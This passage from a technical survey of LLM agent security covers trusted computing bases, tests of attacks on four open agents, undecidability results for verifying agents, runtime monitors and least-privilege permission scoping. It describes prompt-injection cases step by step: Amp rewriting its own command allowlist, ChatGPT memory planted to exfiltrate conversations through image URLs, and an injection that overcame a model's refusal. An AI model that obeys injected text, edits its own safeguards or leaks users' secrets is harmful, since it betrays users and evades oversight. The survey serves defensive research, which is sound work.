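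*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), by a different Zhang, describes PunkGo, a kernel that relies on much less trusted software. The trusted components are the kernel's event log, its permission checker, a ledger that limits each agent's use of resources, and two components that validate and prove entries in the log. Agents, tools, the user's remote console and the network are untrusted. The trusted list is short partly because PunkGo enforces a narrow policy. It keeps a tamper-evident record of agents' actions and holds each agent to its declared targets. This policy does not stop an agent from paying a forged bill within its declared limits.

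*Right to History* criticises an earlier agent operating system, AIOS, for making the language model its TCB. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that users submit to the AIOS server run in the same process as its kernel, so an agent's code can bypass the access checks and reach the kernel's internals directly. If so, the TCB of AIOS contains the code of every agent on the server as well as the model.

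A design can exclude an agent's language model from the TCB and still rely on other trusted models, as Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel does. AgentKernel controls an agent's access to its model, tools and storage. Its formal list of trusted components includes a registry that issues agents' identities, the local kernel, three interfaces to the agent, part of the host operating system, and the cryptography, but not the agent or its language model. However, AgentKernel also uses two classifiers that are themselves language models. One checks incoming text for manipulation, and the other checks whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal. In their discussion of limitations, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that both classifiers are inside the TCB, and that the TCB is large and has not been minimised.

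Whether AgentKernel's two classifiers must be trusted depends on the policy. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel installs a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the host's kernel enforces the list. The list cannot exceed the permissions that the agent and the tool already hold, so an attacker who fooled both classifiers would still be confined to those permissions. The classifiers are therefore outside the TCB for the rule that tools touch only permitted resources, but inside it for the rule that the agent acts as the user intends. Zou and colleagues ask whether fixed checks could replace the second classifier. They have not yet measured the system's performance or its resistance to realistic attacks.

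AgenticOS, also a design proposal, assumes the worst case, in which an attacker can run any code inside the agent's compartment. It keeps credentials outside that compartment but still relies on hardware isolation, a minimal kernel, cryptography and correct policy inputs. The main input is a manifest, which declares the files, network domains and tools that a task needs. All of the agent's permissions derive from it. If a language model drafted the manifest after reading an outsider's text and nobody reviewed the draft, the model would again be part of the TCB because it wrote the policy.

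### Four agents under attack

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues published a test of how much protection four agents have outside the model. OpenClaw offers the widest range of features. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic. Each was the most popular project of its kind on GitHub.

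Pirch and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine and restored it to a clean snapshot before every attack. They used a monitor in the operating system, rather than the agent's own report, to check whether the attacker had achieved their goal, such as changing a protected file. In the 16 scenarios they ran, the attacker either sent messages as another user of the agent or supplied a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in up to three trials. All four agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

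| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The counts give every attack equal weight, and IronClaw's total is low partly because it lacks some features. Leaving out features is a legitimate way to shrink a TCB, but of the attacks that could be tried, 7 of 12 succeeded against IronClaw and 7 of 15 against Nanobot. Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user got the agent to reveal another user's secret, and in the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person.

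Nanobot resisted all five attacks on the boundary between the agent and the host, probably because of its sandbox rather than its short core. The sandbox is off by default, but Pirch and colleagues switched it on because the project's documentation recommends it. The short core did not stop a malicious skill from downloading and running more code, or from overwriting the agent's memory.

Nanobot keeps its core short by moving most functions into tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that this improves security only if the moved code also loses privilege and the core controls how that code interacts with the rest of the system. If a developer moved the bill agent's payment code into a plug-in that still held an unrestricted bank credential, the harness would be shorter, but the TCB would be the same size because the same code would have the same authority.

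NemoClaw's container stopped attackers from changing the agent's code and settings and from reading credentials on the host. All five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory still succeeded, because the container mainly protects the host from the agent and does not isolate users, skills and memory from one another inside it.

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, where changing the model clearly stopped many attacks. To save money, they did not adapt their OpenClaw prompts to the new models, so a more persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often. When Gemini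 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret through IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret but redacted it in its reply, so only the model's redaction kept the secret from the attacker.

### Tampering with settings and memory

One of the 16 scenarios was a request for the agent to edit its own code and remove its security measures, a change that would take effect at the next restart. This request worked only on OpenClaw. Another was a request for the agent to change its configuration file, which worked on OpenClaw and IronClaw. Both scenarios test Anderson's requirement that a checker be tamper-proof, which has to cover the checker's settings as well as its code.

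Researchers found the same weakness in a commercial product. Amp, a programming agent from the company Sourcegraph, kept a list of commands that it could run without asking the developer. The list was in a settings file, and Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that the agent could edit that file. The attack needed three steps:

1. The agent read a text containing an injected instruction.
2. Following the instruction, the agent added a command of the attacker's choice to the list.
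3. The agent ran the command, and the approval check let it through because the command was now on the list.

The attacker could also have the agent add a tool server to the settings, and that server would run the attacker's code. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw promptly after receiving the report in July 2025. In the Claude Code leak, the developers had put an unsafe command on the list. Even a list with no unsafe commands would not have protected Amp, because the agent could rewrite it.

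The case suggests a rule for finding hidden members of the TCB: any component that can change a member, with nothing checking the change, is also a member. Amp's settings file was in its TCB. The model could change that file, so the model was in the TCB too, as was any text that could steer the model. An outsider could therefore change which commands needed approval by leaving a comment in a code repository.

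Amazon's programming agent Kiro had the same flaw, which Amazon fixed by August 2025. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* (2025) recommends that agents write files only with the developer's approval, and that lists of permitted commands move from the project folder to the user's profile. Moving the lists helps only if the agent can't write to the profile, and an agent that runs under the user's account often can. The developer would then have to block the write through the operating system or keep the lists under a different account, as with the payment program above.

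ChatGPT's memory is harder to protect because the agent needs to write to it. In September 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. An untrusted document or website injected an instruction that the app saved as a memory. In every later conversation, the memory caused the app to load an invisible image from the attacker's server, sending the user's text to the attacker in the image's URL.

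OpenAI changed the app so that it checked web addresses before loading them. The researcher, Johann Rehberger, told Futurism that this closed the route by which data left. A malicious document could therefore still plant a memory. If the address check is complete, a hostile memory can no longer send conversations to a stranger through images, so memory is outside the TCB for a policy against that leak. It can still distort the assistant's answers, so memory remains in the TCB for any policy about whether those answers serve the user. Rehberger and others showed a similar corruption of Google Gemini's long-term memory in early 2025, according to OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025).

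Christodorescu and colleagues classify both the Amp and ChatGPT cases as failures to protect the TCB from tampering, but propose different remedies. For Amp, they suggest making the settings file immutable to the agent and having a person approve any change. ChatGPT's memory would be useless if the agent could never write to it, so they suggest either cleaning the text before storage or having the agent propose memories for the user to accept. Cleaning free text usually requires a classifier, which puts a probabilistic component back into the TCB.

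### What cannot be removed

Some components have to enforce the policy, hold the credentials and protect both from other programs. For the bill-paying agent, these are the payment program, the operating system and the hardware. The bank also has to carry out the payments correctly. Designers can make some of these parts smaller or divide their authority, but some form of each will remain in the trusted computing base.

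Attempts to remove the last few trusted components tend to move the trust elsewhere. PunkGo cannot protect its log from someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored records and rebuild the log around them. *Right to History* proposes, as future work, running the kernel in an isolated area of the processor and comparing its log with copies held outside the machine. The user would then depend less on the operating system and more on the processor's manufacturer and whoever holds the copies. AgentKernel's registry has a single signing key, and anyone who stole it could forge an identity for any agent. Zou and colleagues suggest splitting the signing authority among several parties, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one.

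The trusted computing base also includes people. Someone has to decide the policy, and no program can detect when a user sincerely asks for the wrong thing. For this reason, Agent libOS includes the person who approves a request. It also includes any administrator who can edit its database directly.

The policy also depends on facts from outside the system. The payment program refuses every account that the user has not approved, so the user has to approve each new supplier's account. If the user copies the account number from bill.txt, the outsider who wrote the file has in effect written part of the policy, and the program will enforce it. The user can take the bill out of the TCB by getting the account number from another source, for instance by calling the supplier on a telephone number that did not come from the bill. The TCB then includes the supplier's staff and that telephone number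 instead.

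## What can be known before an agent acts

The payment program checks each request as it arrives, so it does not have to predict what the model will do. An alternative is to examine the agent before it starts, establish that it will never request a forbidden payment, and then let it run unchecked. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that no general method can establish this. They also conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents at all, a much stronger claim than their proof supports.

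### The undecidability proof

Let $\Pi$ be a fixed set of permissions. Shi and colleagues call an agent safe if it never generates a sequence of actions that violates $\Pi$, whatever input it receives. A perfect verifier would read the description of any agent and always finish with the correct answer, "safe" or "unsafe".

The proof that no such verifier exists relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a program G that reads a program's text, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if it would stop and stopping if it would not. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what the check predicts, so the check is wrong.

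Shi and colleagues turn a verifier for agents into a solver for the halting problem:

1. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$.
2. Build an agent $A_{M,w}$ whose system prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate $M$ on $w$, and delete the whole file system if and only if the simulation halts. $\Pi$ forbids this deletion.
3. Give $A_{M,w}$ to the verifier.
4. If the verifier answers "unsafe", $M$ halts on $w$. If it answers "safe", $M$ never halts on $w$.

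The construction guarantees that

$$A_{M,w} \text{ violates } \Pi \iff M \text{ halts on } w,$$

so the verifier would answer a question that no program can answer in general.

The agent in this proof ignores all outside text, so the result doesn't depend on prompt injection. It doesn't depend on the randomness of language models either, because the same argument works for an ordinary program that simulates $M$ and then deletes the disk. Operating systems have controlled ordinary programs with fixed permissions for half a century, so undecidability can't explain why permissions would work for conventional software and fail for agents.

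Shi and colleagues object to a checker that judges each action in its current context. They argue that a harmless command to list files may prepare for a later command to delete them, and that foreseeing the second command requires predicting the rest of the run. They also appeal to Rice's theorem. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. They argue that whether a text makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour is such a property, so no perfect filter for injections can exist.

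Rice's original theorem is about the results that programs return, but an agent can delete a disk without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for sequences of actions. The proof builds a program that silently simulates $M$ and starts to misbehave only if the simulation halts. This version of the theorem supports the claim about permissions.

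The claim about injections is weaker. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but a filter usually protects one known agent. If that agent's model has a limited context and always picks its most likely output, a developer can run it once with the suspicious text and once without, and see whether the next tool call changes. The developer still needs to know which change the user would have wanted, which no amount of computation can determine. Amer and colleagues' theorem on harmful messages assumes a recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that an agent does not meet this description just because it reads documents.

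### What the proof leaves possible

Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which examines a program before it runs, from a monitor, which examines each action during the run and can stop the program. A monitor can wait until an agent asks to delete files and then refuse, so it doesn't need to predict the deletion when the agent lists them. The paper proves that a monitor can block every violation without stopping any program that complies, provided that the policy names the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it, whereas no guard can do this from the program's text.

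The operator can easily contain the agent $A_{M,w}$ by running it without permission to delete the file system. If $M$ halts, the agent requests the deletion and the system refuses, so nobody needs to know in advance whether $M$ will halt. The agent is still unsafe as Shi and colleagues define it, because it generated the forbidden request, but the files are intact, which is what the restriction was meant to ensure.

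The proof also assumes unlimited computation. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that agents with external memory and recursive tool use are Turing-complete, meaning they could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A real harness limits the number of steps, and a real model has a finite context. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how a step limit changes the problem for a gatekeeper checking programs that an AI assistant submits. Whether a program does something forbidden within $T$ steps is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run it for $T$ steps in a sandbox and watch.

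A gatekeeper that reads a program's code and always correctly predicts what it will do must take roughly as long on some programs as running them would. This is because a program can contain a copy of the gatekeeper, run it on the program's own code, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the copy finishes while the program still has time to act, the prediction is wrong. Limiting memory doesn't help much, because a program with $m$ bits of memory can pass through up to $2^m$ states before it repeats one.

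Agents pose a further difficulty because the definition of safety covers every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tool output of only 100 tokens can take $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ forms. This number is finite, but far too large for every form to be tested.

A verifier can avoid these drawbacks by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. The Linux kernel does this for small extensions called eBPF programs, which Pérez-Acle cites as an example of a guarantee that is still possible. Such a verifier will reject some safe programs. For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rules, that they fail to approve. The program searches for a proof that the rules approve it and misbehaves only if it finds one.

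Programs like that are contrived, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random ones. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest, which had 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random instructions are very different from code that a model writes, so these rates are weak evidence about deployed agents. An attacker who knows the length of the test can also delay the unsafe action until the test ends.

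Undecidability rules out a verdict that is correct for every agent, but developers can still measure how often a particular agent misbehaves on a particular set of tasks. Shi and colleagues also infer from undecidability that an agent's risk can't be quantified in advance, but that doesn't follow. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorems set no minimum for a guard's average error. Such an average is more useful for assessing the risk of ordinary accidents than the risk of attacks.

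### Harm through permitted actions

The strongest example that Shi and colleagues give does not depend on a theorem. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links. The permission covers both uses, and which one occurs depends on the text the agent has read. Shi and colleagues therefore propose varying permissions with a running score of trust in the agent.

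A monitor that recognises actions by name cannot distinguish the two cases, because both are permitted reads. Amer and colleagues identify a related difficulty when an ordinary action has harmful content. Suppose the bill-paying agent writes a script to a file. Writing files is allowed, and predicting from the text what a script will do when run is undecidable in general. If the script later runs under a monitor too, that monitor can check the script's actions instead. If another person runs it on an unprotected machine, the only chance to stop it was when the agent wrote the file.

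The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but that their guarantees cover only a single step or a short horizon. It also reports that no current system reliably bridges the gap between the safety of each action and the safety of the whole task at scale.

### The exact minimum privilege

The halting problem also rules out an algorithm that computes every task's exact least privilege in advance. For a program $M$ and input $w$, the task "simulate $M$ on $w$ and email me if it halts" requires the right to send email if and only if $M$ halts on $w$. Computing this task's least privilege would therefore decide whether $M$ halts on $w$.

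Few users set such tasks, and the bill-paying agent faces a simpler obstacle. The smallest privilege that lets it pay the bill is the right to send one particular amount to one particular account, and both numbers are in bill.txt. Nobody can specify that privilege until something has read the file, however much computing power they have. Before then, they can only grant a broader privilege, such as payments of up to £500 to approved suppliers.

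Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle in the theorems computational rather than informational, because the gatekeeper there can read the whole program and knows the rule. With the bill, the main problem is missing information. That is more encouraging for least privilege than the proof by Shi and colleagues suggests, because missing information can become available during the run, while the halting problem remains undecidable.

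### Agents that can change permissions

The permission set $\Pi$ has been fixed so far, but some agents can change permissions by sharing files, starting other agents or approving access requests. The current permissions then no longer show what an agent could eventually obtain.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this problem using the same kind of table of subjects, objects and rights as Anderson's reference monitor. It adds a finite list of commands that change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, carries out a short fixed series of operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

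A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that did not hold it before. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Owners legitimately share their files, so the test makes sense only after removing the subjects the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The remaining question is whether anyone else could spread it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every table and every list of commands. They showed that the table can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

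- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state is another right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
- Each command imitates one move by deleting the old rights and entering new ones. If the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

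The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm for detecting leaks would solve the halting problem. The computing power comes from repeating simple, loop-free commands and creating new subjects without limit.

Restrictions make the question decidable, though not always easy. If no command can create anything, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and probably takes exponential time. If every command performs just one operation, an algorithm can answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues thought such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about the one-operation case.

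Suppose the bill-paying agent is allowed to start helper agents, share its rights with them and approve their requests. Reviewing each of these powers separately would not show whether some helper could gain the right to make payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient because agents can combine, approve and amplify permissions. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

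The 1976 paper stresses that its result does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. The easiest case is an agent that cannot change the table, and so cannot leak any right. The payment program works this way, since only the user can edit the list of approved accounts. The programming agent Amp, by contrast, could add commands to its own approved list. Where agents do need to grant access, a monitor can treat each grant as an action and refuse any that would give a helper the right to pay, without working out where earlier grants might have led.

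### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run, knows nothing about the future, and can respond to a violation only by halting the program. The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties, rules stating that some bad thing never happens. (The term is separate from "safe" in the work of Harrison and colleagues.) If $P$ is the set of runs that a rule allows, the rule is a safety property when every forbidden run $\sigma$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can redeem:

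$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \tau :\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any continuation.

The daily limit on payments is a safety property. Any run that breaks it does so at a definite payment, and later good behaviour doesn't undo the breach. If the agent has already sent $s$ pounds today and requests a payment of $a$ pounds, the monitor allows it only when

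$$s + a \le 500.$$

The checker needs to remember one number and the date. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses a similar rule, a daily cap for each recipient, for an assistant that sends email and makes payments. Ray proves that a checker that decides before each tool call can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose violations it can recognise from the agent's past actions and the facts available to it.

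Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks every send in the second. This would stop the injected email in the bill example, because the agent must read bill.txt before it encounters the injection. It would also stop the agent from emailing the user a receipt. The rule prevents leaks only if "send" covers every way of sending data, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried in the system.

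Several reasonable rules for the bill-paying agent, such as "the supplier is eventually paid", are not safety properties. No finite delay breaks this rule, because the agent's next action could still be the payment. A monitor can block the agent's other actions, but it can't make the agent pay. Adding a deadline of Friday makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the agent.

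The monitor cannot enforce the rule "The payment reference reveals nothing about the user's other files" for a different reason. Whether the reference reveals anything depends on what it would have been if the files had been different, so checking the rule requires comparing several possible runs, and the monitor observes only one. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, for instance that the agent never opens the other files, but this blocks some harmless work.

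The rule "pay only what the user owes" cannot be expressed in terms of what the monitor observes. In two runs, bill.txt could contain the same text and the agent could send £240 to the same account, which belongs to the supplier in one case and to an outsider in the other. The runs look identical to the monitor, so any rule about runs must allow both or forbid both. A list of approved accounts can separate them, but only because someone has checked who owns the account. A language model could guess the missing fact, but the monitor would then enforce that guess even when it is wrong. Ray makes the same distinction for a rule against emailing personal data, where only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains any.

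### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modelled monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extends the analysis to programs that may run forever.

One example from Ray is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions has no good choice when the agent requests the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a payment that the agent was about to confirm. An edit automaton can withhold the payment while letting the agent continue as if it had gone through. It then releases both actions in order when the confirmation arrives,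 or never sends the payment if no confirmation comes.

Ligatti and colleagues use the term "renewal properties" for the rules that this technique can enforce. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property qualifies, as do many rules about completing transactions. The monitor must also be able to decide whether each finite run is valid, and the rule must allow doing nothing.

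The technique fails if the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it holds. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always starts a new payment before confirming the last one. Every payment may eventually be confirmed, but at least one is always outstanding, so no finite part of the run is valid. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes.

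A monitor can't hold back an action if the agent's next step depends on its real result, such as the reply to an email or the receipt number for a bank payment. Where delay is possible, *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's doubtful file changes and network requests until there is more evidence. Delay helps only if new evidence appears. A monitor could hold the payment for the forged bill until Friday and still see nothing wrong with it, unless someone had called the supplier.

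## Granting only the privileges a task needs

A monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written, and for a conventional program the developer usually writes them. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of purposes, picks its permissions from a list that the operating system provides, and shows them to the user at installation. A reviewer can read the app's code to see whether it needs each permission. An agent has no single-purpose program to analyse, and its developer doesn't know what it will be used for. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has only a task described in ordinary language, and that the task can change over time.

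One example is a browser agent working in GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track problems, called issues. A user asks the agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user then asks it to summarise issue 745, it only needs to read the issue. If it keeps the right to comment, a sentence that a stranger wrote in the issue could lead it to post something in the user's name.

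No fixed set of privileges suits both requests, so the policy has to come from the task. In 2026, an international group of researchers, AI developers and government institutes listed least privilege among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but the principle alone isn't enough to work out what a task needs.

### What over-privilege means

Let $G$ be the set of operations that an agent's permissions allow, and $N$ the set that its task needs. The agent's over-privilege is

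$$G \setminus N,$$

meaning everything in $G$ that is not in $N$. If $N$ contains something outside $G$, the agent has too little privilege and the task fails. The size of the excess depends on how finely the operations are described, and an agent can have the right tools and still hold far too much. The bill-paying agent can exceed its needs at five levels:

| Level | Too much | Enough to pay the bill |
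|---|---|---|
| Tool | File reader, payments and email | File reader and payments |
| Operation | Single payments and standing orders | A single payment |
| Argument | Any amount to any account | The amount owed, to the supplier's account |
| Data sent | A payment reference with text from other files | The invoice number |
| Duration | The right to pay stays after the bill is settled | The right ends with the payment |

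Surapani and colleagues list similar levels and add delegation, since a helper agent should not receive more authority than its subtask requires.

OAuth, the standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service, grants permission for a type of operation, like most of today's web permissions. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast the right to make transfers with the right to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth grants the first even when the user's task implies only the second. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes their system, adds that the service cannot tell one permitted use of the credential from another.

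An agent can keep a right for longer than it needs even when every individual check is correct. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes authorising each call from keeping least privilege over a right's whole lifetime. An agent that still holds last week's right to comment on issue 745 will pass every check when it comments today. Zhang and colleagues argue that any extra right should lapse as soon as the action that required it is complete. Their proposed framework, AgentSandbox, creates a new agent for each task, gives it only the personal data that the task needs, and ends it afterwards, along with any injection that has taken it over.

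In practice, a task often has no single smallest sufficient grant, contrary to what the subtraction suggests, because services bundle permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's services, at least two sufficient grants were each as small as possible, and none contained another. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the rates describe the permission systems rather than what users ask for.

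More than one permission is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which can change something, while another allows 565, of which 61 can change something. Which one to grant depends on whether the organisation is more concerned about the total number of operations allowed or the number that can change something.

A single risk score hides that choice. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and in the two main modes, both permissions in 67.4% and 74.4% of such pairs got the same rating. In one of these pairs, the first permission reaches 355 endpoints and the second reaches 11. Xu also had six frontier models choose among sufficient grants of various sizes, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Most benchmarks would score that as nearly perfect, but in 22.1% of decisions, another option was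 at least as good as the one chosen on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### How much excess agents carry

Companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, covering every tool that its role might need, according to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Consumer products have a similar problem. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For each one they compared the permissions it requested with the least that its advertised actions required. Six requested too much:

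| Connector | API methods its permissions allowed | API methods under the least grant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors only offered features for reading emails and events, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting them. The companies may have corrected these settings since. Comparing permissions with all of a connector's features also understates the excess for any one task. Someone who asks only for tomorrow's appointments needs far less access than the full set of features requires.

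Agents also send more data than their tools need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained unnecessary private data. When the models were told to minimise private data and shown examples, 36% to 76% of calls still contained unnecessary data. In one example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent sends the weather service the centre's name and street address, although the service needs only the city. These are older models, and Li and Xu chose requests that naturally contain personal details, so current agents on ordinary tasks may well do better.

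ToolMinimize is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites the arguments of each call. It can delete an optional field, replace an address with a city, substitute a placeholder, or shorten a value such as a set of coordinates. To measure the effect, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost,

$$PC = \sum_j S_j \, E \, N_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the sensitivity of item $j$ from 1 to 4, $E$ is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no contract, and $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The weather request scores 4 for the hospital's name and 3 each for the street and the postcode, a total of 10. After the rewrite to "New York, NY" it scores 0.

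Across 307 calls by the three models, the rewriting cut this cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, and all the rewritten arguments remained valid for the task. Detection is the weak point, because the default detector found only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. Rewriting also can't help where the tool needs the sensitive value. For example, a payment reference that names a clinic reveals something about the user's health to the bank, but the clinic may need it to match the payment to a patient.

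### Lists of tools and bundles of permissions

Several designs now derive a policy for each task. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating them. They propose measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. Each design below has its own tests, on different tasks and models, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

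The simplest policy is a list of allowed tools that the developer writes by hand, based on the agent's role. The list takes little work to write and is easy to check, but it cannot distinguish issue 745 from issue 746, or the supplier's account from an outsider's. A language model can instead choose the tools for each task before the agent starts, but the resulting list has the same limitation. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter and found that it lost more utility and let through more attacks than the paper's own system, because it either blocked a tool entirely or allowed it with any arguments. Noyan proposes adding rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, which would cover leaks that need several harmless-looking tools.

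MiniScope works with the bundles that services already offer, which OAuth calls scopes. It reads the agent's plan, a list of the calls it intends to make, together with each service's public documentation of which scopes authorise which calls. It outputs the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that are new. Let $S_i$ be the scopes that authorise call $i$, let $x_v$ be 1 if the grant includes scope $v$ and 0 if not, and let $c_v$ be the number of methods that scope $v$ allows. MiniScope solves

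$$\min \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in S_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more scopes than the task needs. Suppose the first call accepts either scope A or the broader scope B, and the second call accepts only B. Choosing separately grants both A and B, although B alone is enough. The problem is common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

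Language models were worse than MiniScope at choosing scopes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, proprietary models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time and open-weight models 20% to 34%. For tasks spanning several applications, GPT 5's grants allowed on average 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope made tasks take 1% to 6% longer.

"Best" here means best by MiniScope's measure, which counts methods. In Xu's BigQuery example, this measure would select the permission with 286 methods, even though that permission lets its holder change more than the alternative does. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but someone still has to choose it.

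A more serious limitation is that MiniScope computes the least privilege for the agent's plan, which the agent may have written after reading hostile text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. Protection then depends on the user, who sees the surprising request and can refuse it. If an earlier grant already covered deletion, MiniScope would allow the call. It also doesn't check arguments, so a scope for making payments would allow a payment to the forged account number.

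### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hide dangerous tools from the agent until the task needs them. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level, and the facts that authorise its use. The mechanism reads these contracts and outputs the set of tools the agent may call at the next step.

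The mechanism first looks for the cheapest route from the current state to the goal. Each step costs 1, plus a penalty $\lambda$ multiplied by the tool's risk, which is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. If $F_t$ is the set of tools that could come next on that route and $s_t$ the set of facts established so far, the visible tools are

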